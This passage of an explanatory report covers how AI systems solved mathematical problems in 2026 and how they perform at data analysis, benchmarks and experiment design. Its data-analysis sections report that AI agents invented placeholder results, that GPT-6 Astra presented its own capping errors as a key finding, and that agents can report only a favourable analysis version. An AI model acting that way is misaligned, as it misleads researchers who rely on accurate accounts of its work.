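Mistakes in the statement are now a bigger concern than mistakes in the proof. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already contained the statement. Buzzard gives two harder cases on Xena. One team needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib to state the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they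 are right is that the proof went through, since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because a wrong definition can also make a theorem easier to prove.

Passing Lean's check also doesn't show that a result matters. Lean would accept a valid proof of 7 + 5 = 12 just as it would accept one of the Riemann hypothesis. In February 2026 the start-up Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a known theorem about packing spheres, which a team of mathematicians was already formalising by hand. Avigad and colleagues report that the team threw away the AI's code because they found it harder to clean up than to replace.

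### From help to lead

The first successes came from problems where a program could score each answer. DeBardeleben describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method. In the first half of 2025, Terence Tao and three other mathematicians tried the system on 67 problems. It beat the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Most of the improvements were small, and an expert might have matched any one of them in a few months, but the team spent a day or two on each, often outside its own specialities.

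Chatbots needed more supervision. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to work on a question open since 1983, whether an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a function by moving downhill with some momentum always converges. ChatGPT supplied many of the ideas but could not identify the correct ones, so Ryu picked the useful steps out of its wrong proofs and fed them back. A simplified version took about 12 hours over three days, and the full proof took a few more days.

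GPT-5 played a similar part in work on the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to DeBardeleben, it searched the literature and generated proofs, which experts then corrected. Literature search alone can help a lot, because the proof a mathematician needs sometimes already exists in an obscure paper. At that stage, OpenAI said that scientists defined the questions, chose the methods and validated the results.

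In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants one week to have their AI models answer ten research questions, which mathematicians had chosen because the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Human Progress quotes OpenAI's announcement of ten more results, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to quantum complexity.

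Howlett reports in *The summer AI ate math* that in July, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough for a tweet. The conjecture concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A standard calculation, the Jacobian determinant, tests whether such a formula can be undone near any given point. The conjecture said that if this calculation always gives the same non-zero number, the formula can be undone everywhere. People had tried and failed for decades to find a counterexample, but checking one takes only routine algebra. A mathematician works out the determinant and confirms that two different inputs give the same output.

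### The Navier–Stokes result and the dispute over credit

OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result on 8 September. For an incompressible fluid, the equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure (divided by the constant density), ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid and the right side is the force on each unit of its mass, so the equation is Newton's second law. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. Viscosity smooths out differences in speed, while the term (u·∇)u can sharpen them. Mathematicians had not known whether the sharpening could outpace the smoothing.

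The agents proved that it can. In their solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets up a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite. A simpler case shows how that is possible. Suppose the speed doubles every time the width of the moving region halves. Each time, the region holds an eighth as much mass and the square of the speed is four times as large, so the energy halves. If each stage takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages fit into a finite time.

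The proof needs the outside force. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the case without an outside force was still unsolved in September, and puts the cost of the computing at $15 million or more. Williams reports that in November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a stronger solution.

The same two people were at the centre of the dispute over the September proof. They had used AI models, including OpenAI's, to show that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI began its search on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It later traced the rumour to the pair. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this, saying that the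 company's Euler proof worked in a totally different way, although its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. Both efforts built on ideas from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody looked up the pair's user data. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. Nobody outside the company can settle this. By OpenAI's own account, the rumour helped to prompt the search, but it did not point to this problem in particular, since the agents started on every open Millennium problem. As a result of the controversy, researchers now have to ask whether they can safely use the companies' tools for unpublished work (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*,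 2026). A second controversy followed within days, over a new human record related to the twin prime conjecture, which is about pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 (Mackenzie, *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*, 2026).

### From 722 manuscripts to the Riemann hypothesis

By 21 September the same internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems. If each family settles one problem, the success rate was about 9%. Even a rate this low is useful, because the problems were open and the model could try thousands of them. According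 to DeBardeleben, an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula for estimating them gives about 78,628, so it is off by 130. Bernhard Riemann found that the size of such errors depends on the zeta function:

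ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum makes sense only for some values of s, but mathematicians can extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis states that every value of s at which the function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, has a real part of exactly 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that this gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can be from the estimate.

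Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, and the height of the wave at a number x grows roughly like x raised to the real part of the zero. With a real part of 1/2, the wave grows like the square root of x. The proof rules out larger waves, such as those from a zero with a real part of 0.9, which would have allowed much larger errors. For a number with about 100 digits, the wave's height is roughly 10⁵⁰ if the real part is 1/2 and 10⁹⁰ if it is 0.9.

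According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Single prompts were enough for most of the October results, but the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem, still involved an expert who had thought about it since he was a student.

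### The degree–diameter table

Famous problems are a poor measure of pace because each is a one-off. DeBardeleben uses a public table of records for a problem about networks. The problem is to find the largest number of points a network can have if each point has at most d connections (the degree) and you can get from any point to any other in at most k steps (the diameter). With three connections per point and two steps, the answer is 10. From any starting point you can reach at most three points in the first step and six more in the second, and there is a network that achieves the full 1 + 3 + 6. For most larger values nobody knows the answer, so the table lists the largest network found so far for each of 126 combinations of d and k.

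The table's log shows 192 record replacements in 2026 up to 7 October, nearly five a week, in 80 of the 126 entries. DeBardeleben cautions that incomplete reporting in earlier years makes the rise look steeper than it was, and that the timing does not prove AI caused it. Since only 80 entries changed, at least 112 of the replacements beat a record that was itself set in 2026, so the number of entries improved is better evidence than the total number of replacements. Almost two thirds of the table improved in nine months, which shows how fast a field can move when computers can both propose answers and check them exactly. However, finding a larger network does not necessarily bring anyone closer to the general answer.

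### What became slow instead

As AI made proofs easier to produce, reading them became the slow part. At one week per manuscript, one expert would need almost 14 years to read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Many experts could share the work, but only a few people know some of these subjects well enough, and they have their own research to do.

Formal checking saves less time than one might expect. Buzzard reports that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. By mid-November, people had not yet run all the necessary tests on many of the papers, although Buzzard had no reason to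 expect failures.

Correcting proofs also takes time. By then, three papers without Lean code had been retracted because of a sign error, and Avigad and colleagues found that many of the written proofs differ from their formal versions, sometimes significantly. They describe most of the write-ups as impenetrable. In September, Aaronson thought that probably no human had yet read and understood the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. Romero reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof but gave up on a draft of more than 250,000 pages.

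Attribution is difficult even when nobody is in dispute. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues asked a version of Google's Gemini to prove a simple case, and from its elegant proof they saw how to prove the general one. "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked. Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) had warned in March, in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, that companies train models on mathematicians' work in an opaque way that threatens the usual rules of credit. They also warned that AI-written papers were further straining an overstretched publishing system.

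Some of this backlog comes from the way companies release results, so it could shrink. Nine prominent researchers formed an independent group, AGMAI, to advise AI companies on publishing mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company used the group's advice for the October release, set up procedures for revisions and citations, and will improve the writing in future. Avigad and colleagues praise two earlier results, OpenAI's on the unit-distance problem and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function, because other mathematicians understood and built on both. AI could also write better explanations, but people still have to learn new ideas before using them, and they don't learn faster when AI finds more results.

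### Where AI still falls short

The search for unusual elliptic curves shows a different kind of limit. Elliptic curves are curves such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for points on them whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. One such point on this curve is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, which gives another point with fractional coordinates, and repeating the process gives more. The rank of a curve is roughly the number of separate starting points needed to generate all the others this way, which is 1 for this curve.

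People took 18 years to make their last advance in the record for curve rank, and then AI found curves of rank at least 30 and 31 in August 2026, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*. Bischoff writes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude took only days to beat the old record. By November the record was at least 32, according to Quanta's article on the race for high-rank curves. The searches got further than people had, but they used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. It was still unknown whether ranks have an upper limit, which is the question that makes the records interesting.

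AI is not necessarily limited to extending known methods. In 2025, Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a particular kind of large example in the study of shuffles, and it wrote a short program that produced one. When they studied the program, they noticed that it was building high-dimensional cubes, a structure that Williamson said had been there unseen for 50 years. AlphaEvolve had found something new, but the researchers recognised what it was. A stronger model in late 2026 might well have pointed it out. There is still much less evidence that AI can choose fruitful questions than that it can answer the ones people choose, because nearly all the celebrated results of 2026 answered questions that people had already asked.

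### Fields without a mechanical checker

In mathematics, unlike in most sciences, checking an answer is far easier than finding it, and a wrong answer cannot pass just because it sounds convincing. Some problems in computing share these advantages. FunSearch, an earlier system similar to AlphaEvolve, found better rules for packing items into as few containers as possible, and a program can test such a rule by counting the containers it uses. Results like those of 2026 should carry over most easily to such problems.

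Unlike mathematics, physics requires measurement, as the Navier–Stokes result illustrates. The proof shows that the equations allow infinite speed, which real water cannot reach. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules. To find out where the equations stop describing water, a physicist has to measure it rather than check a proof in Lean.

The October papers are limited evidence of how AI performs when no software checks its work. Roughly 400 of them had no Lean code, and the three known retractions are less than 1% of those. That is encouraging, but few people had read the papers closely, so the true error rate may be much higher. A sceptical reader of a proof can at least find the mistake at a desk, while a biologist who doubts an AI's explanation of why a drug works may have to repeat the experiment.

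Better reasoning should still help in biology and physics, since a model that can find a long proof can probably also find flaws in an experimental plan or derive what a theory predicts. But biologists and physicists won't be able to confirm the results as quickly as mathematicians could. Data analysis and simulation fall somewhere in between, because a computer shows at once whether the code runs, but code that runs can still use the wrong data or answer the wrong question.

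## Data analysis, coding and computer-based studies

Many scientists do their studies entirely on a computer, using data that telescopes, hospitals or censuses have already collected. Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, is an example. Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why can’t Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* that a sizable part of epidemiology re-analyses existing data, which makes the field better suited to AI than sciences that depend on physical experiments.

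How well AI does in such fields depends partly on how quickly mistakes show up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Aardvark Weather, which in 2025 became the first AI system to run the full weather-forecasting process. Researchers can check a forecast for tomorrow against the actual weather a day later. AI has made less progress in climate modelling, which projects decades ahead to conditions that no training data cover. Most data analysis includes some steps that researchers can test quickly and some that they can't.

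### One dataset, from raw file to paper

Suppose the team searching for an antibiotic wants to know how its new compound kills the bacterium. The team grows six flasks of bacteria with the compound and six without, and a sequencing machine measures how active each of the bacterium's 4,000 genes is in each flask. The team then gives the data files to an AI agent.

The agent first cleans the data, turning millions of fragments of genetic sequence into a table with 4,000 rows and 12 columns. A simple test will catch an empty column or a negative count, but not a difference in how the samples were handled. If a technician sequenced all the treated flasks on Monday and all the untreated ones on Tuesday, any overnight drift in the machine will look like an effect of the compound. The table doesn't show when each flask was sequenced, so the agent would need to see the laboratory notebook.

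Next, the agent chooses a statistical model, which determines how large a difference has to be to count. With the usual 5% threshold, a gene that the compound does not affect still has a 5% chance of passing. If the compound did nothing, about 200 of the 4,000 genes would pass by chance. The strictest standard correction divides the 5% by the number of genes. A referee can see from the methods section whether the agent applied a correction, so a missing one is fairly easy to catch.

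Then the agent writes the code, which may run without error messages and still give a wrong answer. The team can test for this by adding a known effect to the data. For instance, they can multiply the counts of 50 genes by ten in the treated columns and check that the program finds those 50.

That test won't help if the agent fails to process a file and invents numbers instead. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) found made-up or placeholder results among the failures of AI agents on long biological analyses, mostly in low-scoring runs. Koch works at Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI systems for research.

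A careful analyst also checks whether the result survives reasonable changes, such as leaving out an odd-looking flask. The same freedom lets an agent search for a version with a striking result and report only that one. If the compound has no effect on a gene and the agent tries k independent versions of the analysis, the chance that at least one passes the 5% threshold is:

1 − 0.95^k

If each version of an analysis has an independent 5% chance of producing a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64% for 20 versions and over 99% for 100. Versions of one analysis share the same data, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. People also try multiple versions, but a person might try 20 in a week, while an agent could try thousands overnight. Testing the final program will not expose the problem, because the program is correct and the evidence is in the versions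 the agent discarded.

The team can require a log of every version, choose the analysis before the agent sees the data and stick to it, or hold some data back for a final check. Bespoke Labs uses held-back data in AutoResearchExam, a test in which agents work for 24 hours on machine-learning problems. The agents can see their scores on one set of data, but a hidden set shows whether their solutions work more generally.

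Errors of interpretation are harder to test for, because a correct calculation can still be misread. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* describes a case in which GPT-5.5 correctly calculated correlations from a file of gene scores but named a different gene from the official answer. In that file, a lower score meant cells depended more on the gene, so the expected answer required reversing the sign.

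*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that, in a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of the models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Fluent writing can make such errors harder to spot. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher had Claude Opus 4.5 analyse data and write an article about the results. The article looked acceptable but had so many problems of fact and style that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

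### Scores that went out of date

The AI Index report includes widely quoted scores from PaperArena, a test in which agents answer research questions by combining evidence from several papers, using tools for search and calculation. The best agent got 38.8% right, against 83.5% for experts with PhDs. That agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, so the agent's score reflects an earlier generation of AI.

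The other score, about 17%, comes from BixBench, a test in which agents analyse real biological data to answer questions. FutureHouse, which helped develop the test, got that score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9% with GPT-4o. By June 2026, LLM Stats (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 80.5%.

Ambiguous questions caused some of the early failures. After other researchers removed or rewrote them, GPT-5.5 answered 49 of the remaining 50 questions correctly, and two other AI set-ups answered 42 and 44. GPT-5.5 had web access and written guides to scientific tasks. The set-ups without web access made most of their mistakes where they lacked reference material, such as databases of what genes do, which a scientist would also struggle without.

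BioMysteryBench is a newer test that uses messy datasets from real research. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* says the company developed it because earlier tests did not quite measure whether a model could find creative solutions to open-ended problems. On 5 November 2026, Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with 81%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80%, and each problem took it about nine minutes and cost about 37 cents.

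AI has therefore far exceeded the 17% figure on short analyses, but longer ones remain difficult. BixBench3, the test that Koch describes, has 20 tasks, each drawn from a published study. The agent receives the research question, a general plan and an average of 67 gigabytes of raw data. It has to produce between 4 and 14 results, such as a table of genes whose activity changed, and a program compares each one with the published version. In August 2026, the best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48%. By mid-October, according to Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon led with 52%, at a cost of $59 per task.

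Scores fell only slightly as the analyses required more stages. Averaged across the models in August, agents got 30% of the results right when they came straight from the raw data and 24% when they needed three or more stages. If each stage had an independent 30% chance of success, all three would succeed less than 3% of the time. The errors therefore seem to cluster, with some runs going wrong early and others remaining correct throughout.

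Koch's review of the failures supports the same conclusion. Stopping too early and repeating the same failed step were both about twice as common in the worst quarter of runs as in all runs. Another AI model classified the failures, so these counts depend on its judgment. A run that stops halfway is easy to notice because results are missing.

BixBench3 may understate what agents can do, since it treats the published results, which may contain errors, as correct. But agents get the question and the methods in advance, so a high score would not show that they can decide what is worth studying.

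### Systems that do the whole study

Some systems produce the entire paper. The best-known, the AI Scientist-v2 from the company Sakana AI, does machine-learning research. Experiments in this field are computer programs, so the system can run them itself. It uses a tree search, writing several versions of the code, running them and developing the more promising ones further. It does not need people to write a code template first.

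In 2025 a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, accepted one of the system's papers after peer review. Stanford HAI calls it the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review at a workshop. This was a milestone, but workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference and often accept preliminary work. Reviewers also rarely rerun the experiments. Selective reporting is a particular concern with this method because the tree search abandons versions that do badly, and readers of the finished paper may never learn how many there were.

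In a run of up to 12 hours, Edison Scientific's Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code on average. Scientists who worked with it estimated that one run did roughly six months of research. Stricter tests of AI systems have produced much less favorable results. On ReplicationBench, which covers astrophysics, the leading models of 2025 scored below 20% at replicating entire papers, and the best agents on BixBench3 still miss almost half of the results.

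### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Tests with an answer key leave out much of what a researcher does, such as deciding which result matters. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, therefore tested AI models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. It graded the models against the standard it expects of employees, with a score of 100% meaning that it could safely hand over the task.

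Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, both averaging 65%. Hong and colleagues note that a person who submitted work of that quality would have had every task rejected or sent back for revision. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

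In the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

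The failure on every task overstates AI's weakness, because Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered and keeps only those it cannot yet do well enough. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The results also come from a single organisation with its own house style, and a biology group might rank the models differently.

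### How much time AI saves

Even work that needs correction can save time, but people are poor judges of how much. The best-known evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between February and June 2025, it ran a trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Dubach (2026) recounts that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them 20% faster.

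Those AI tools are now old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results from METR (2026). Negative numbers mean that AI saved time.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
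| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

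Suppose, for example, that all of a programmer's tasks take equally long by hand, and that AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 90% on the other half. The overall saving is 50%, but if the programmer withholds the tasks in the second half, the trial measures a saving of only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some programmers.

A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem of withheld tasks by giving all participants the same one. They had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because nobody worked without AI, this measures only the gain from a better model. The task also suits AI unusually well,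 because timing the program shows at once whether a change has helped.

### What scientists hand over, and the cost of checking

AI is already a common research tool. Stanford HAI counts about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than the year before. Earth science had the highest share of AI-related papers, at 8.8%. These figures are only a rough measure of how much scientists use AI, because they include papers about AI methods and may miss scientists who used a chatbot to fix their code but didn't mention it.

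The division of labour that Koch describes is close to the routine-tool scenario. The scientist chooses the question and the main methods, then leaves the details of the analysis to the agent. Whether this saves time depends heavily on checking. Suppose an analysis takes T hours by hand, briefing the AI takes b hours, checking its work takes c hours, and the result is good enough to use with probability q. If the scientist redoes every unusable result by hand, the average time is:

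b + c + (1 − q)T

Suppose an analysis takes 20 hours by hand, and briefing an AI to do it takes one hour. If checking takes four hours and the AI succeeds 80% of the time, the scientist spends nine hours on average and works 2.2 times as fast. If checking takes ten hours, the average rises to 15 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.3. With that much checking, even an AI that never failed would give a speed-up of only 1.8, unless the scientist trusted it enough to check less. The formula also assumes that checking catches every bad result, which is optimistic for errors like the one with the Monday and Tuesday flasks.

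The best tasks to hand over are therefore those that take a long time to do but little time to check. A chart is a good example, because an expert can usually compare it with the data in minutes. A Kosmos run is a poor one if somebody has to read all the code. At 500 lines an hour, reading 42,000 lines would take 84 hours, or more than two working weeks, for a run that lasted half a day. A scientist would probably test the main conclusions and skip most of the code, accepting some risk.

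Software companies have already run into this bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but output did not rise in proportion. When firms used AI agents, code review slowed the work. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Scientific code may be even harder to review, because a company often hears from its customers when a program fails, while a wrong estimate in a paper can go unnoticed for years.

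AI could take over some of the checking too. It can run the planted-effect test, look for missing corrections and repeat an analysis from the raw data. But a model that rates its own output above better work by people is a poor judge of its own conclusions. For now, a scientist still has to decide whether the result supports the paper's claims.

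## Designing and running experiments

When the data needed to answer a question do not exist yet, a scientist has to decide which experiment to run, and then a person or a robot has to run it. AI helps with both steps, but an experiment that a computer chooses in seconds can take months to run.

### How software chooses the next experiment

Most programs that choose experiments repeat the same cycle. They start with a model of what is known and how uncertain it is, score each possible experiment by how much it would probably reduce that uncertainty, and pick the one with the highest score. When the result comes in, they update the model and score the remaining experiments again.

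Suppose the antibiotic team wants to know how its compound kills the bacterium. The team thinks there is a 40% chance that the compound weakens the cell wall, a 40% chance that it stops the cell making proteins, a 10% chance that it blocks the copying of DNA and a 10% chance that it punctures the membrane. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each explanation, and the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The team starts with 1.72 bits of entropy. The expected information from an experiment is the current entropy minus the average entropy left afterwards. The team can choose from three tests, which we assume for simplicity never give a wrong answer.

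| Test | What it shows | Cost | Expected information | Information per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dye test | Whether the membrane leaks | $150 | 0.47 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Microscopy | Whether the damage is at the cell's surface or inside | $200 | 1.00 bit | 0.50 bits |
| Sequencing resistant mutants | Which of the four explanations is right | $1,000 | 1.72 bits | 0.17 bits |

The dye test is the cheapest, but it would probably just confirm that the membrane is intact, which the team already suspects. Microscopy gives the most information per dollar, so the program picks it first. If microscopy shows damage at the surface, the cell wall is 80% likely and the membrane 20%. The dye test would then provide 0.72 bits of information and distinguish between the two, for a total of $350. If the damage is inside, the dye test won't help and the team has to pay for sequencing, bringing the total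 to $1,200. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average cost is $775, compared with $1,000 for sequencing immediately.

A team in a hurry might still sequence first, for instance if the microscope is booked until next month. The program will account for that delay only if someone has included time as a factor in the score.

Often the question is where something is largest, such as the brightest spot on a sample. Programs then tend to use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at every untested point and estimates how far off each prediction might be. A common score is

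μ + κσ

where μ is the predicted value, σ is the uncertainty and κ sets how much the program values exploring. Suppose one point has a prediction of 8 and an uncertainty of 1, and another has a prediction of 6 and an uncertainty of 4. With κ = 1 the scores are 9 and 10, so the program tries the uncertain point. With κ = 0.5 they are 8.5 and 8, and it stays with the safer one.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) used scores of this kind to map films of tiny semiconductor rods at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-ray beams. To find the edge of a region, they switched to a score that favours uncertain points where the prediction changes fastest.

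### Melvin's quantum experiments

In 2014 Mario Krenn, a doctoral student at the University of Vienna, was looking for a way to produce a particular quantum state of light. He and his colleagues had spent months at a blackboard without finding one. Krenn then wrote a program called Melvin and left it running overnight, and by morning it had found a design, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*.

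*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes Melvin, a program that designs experiments from standard parts such as mirrors, beam splitters and holograms. Melvin places parts at random along the paths of the light, calculates the resulting quantum state, and compares it with the user's criteria. If the state fails, Melvin starts again; otherwise it removes unnecessary parts and reports the design.

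For one problem with about 10¹⁵ possible arrangements, the program Melvin ran for roughly 150 hours on a laptop and found 51 that entangle particles of light in different ways. Measurements on entangled particles are linked even when the particles are far apart. Melvin can also save a successful design and use it as a part in later ones. On a second problem, it searched for 250 hours without reusing designs and didn't find two of the four kinds of design that Krenn's team compared. When it could reuse designs, it found each of the four kinds within a few hours.

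Melvin can do this because quantum theory predicts very accurately what each arrangement will do. Its "experiments" are calculations, so the search cannot reveal anything that the theory does not already imply. People chose the question, the parts and the criteria. They also had to build the apparatus, and the experiment took four more years to work. Robert Fickler, who worked on it, told Quanta that Melvin's contribution was more about speed than creative insight, and that the team could have found the design too but didn't.

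*Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) reports that laboratories have since built many computer-designed quantum experiments. Melvin's successor, PyTheus, found a simpler way to entangle two particles that have never interacted. Krenn was at first convinced the design must be wrong, and his team checked it with a separate mathematical analysis. In December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment, and it worked (Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*).

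### Co-Scientist and the liver drugs

Biology rarely has a theory precise enough for a search like Melvin's. Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Nature* in May (Google DeepMind, 2026), therefore ranks ideas by having its agents debate them. A high rank means that an idea did well in these debates, which is much weaker evidence than a laboratory result.

Two microbiologists at Imperial College London, José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa, tried Co-Scientist on a question about how a type of virus spreads its genetic information. They had already found the answer in the laboratory but had not published it. Co-Scientist produced the same hypothesis, along with several poor ones. This is impressive, but Penadés and Costa knew which hypothesis was right because they had done the experiments. Another laboratory would have had to test the hypotheses to find out. Penadés thought the system had assembled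 pieces already in the literature. He doubted that a machine could ask a very good question, which he considered the most valuable part of research.

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, compared Co-Scientist's suggestions with his own in a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He asked Co-Scientist for three candidates and picked two himself because they featured prominently in the research literature. He then tested all five on living human liver cells. Google DeepMind reports that his own picks showed no benefit and that Co-Scientist's list did better.

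Five drugs are too few to show that the AI is generally the better judge, and a drug that works on cells in a dish may fail in patients. The same applies to the leukaemia drugs that Google's researchers found with the system, which inhibited tumour cells in the laboratory at doses that doctors could plausibly use. In each case people chose the disease and decided what to test, and the test relied on cells that laboratories already knew how to grow.

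### A closed-loop laboratory

A closed-loop laboratory also automates the bench work. The largest published example so far combines OpenAI's GPT-5 with robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues set out to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This technique produces proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-open cells, rather than in living cells.

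In each round, GPT-5 wrote recipes for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 recipes in four copies, plus controls. Software rejected any plate that the robots could not make. The robots then mixed the ingredients, left them to react for about 20 hours and measured how brightly each well glowed, because the test protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next plates. In six months the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. (OpenAI gives higher totals in its announcement: more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates.)

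The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. Cheaper ingredients and higher yield contributed about equally to the saving, as a litre of the new mixture costs about 23% less and yields 27% more protein.

People produced part of that gain. Early notebook entries showed that identical wells gave very different results, so Ginkgo's staff tested and reformulated the stock solutions by hand, which cut the typical variation from over 40% to 17%. They also bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Before the fourth round, staff improved the DNA template and the cell extract, while GPT-5 gained access to the internet and a paper describing the record to beat. Performance then jumped, but because so much had changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5. The work also used only one test protein, so the best recipe may not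 suit others.

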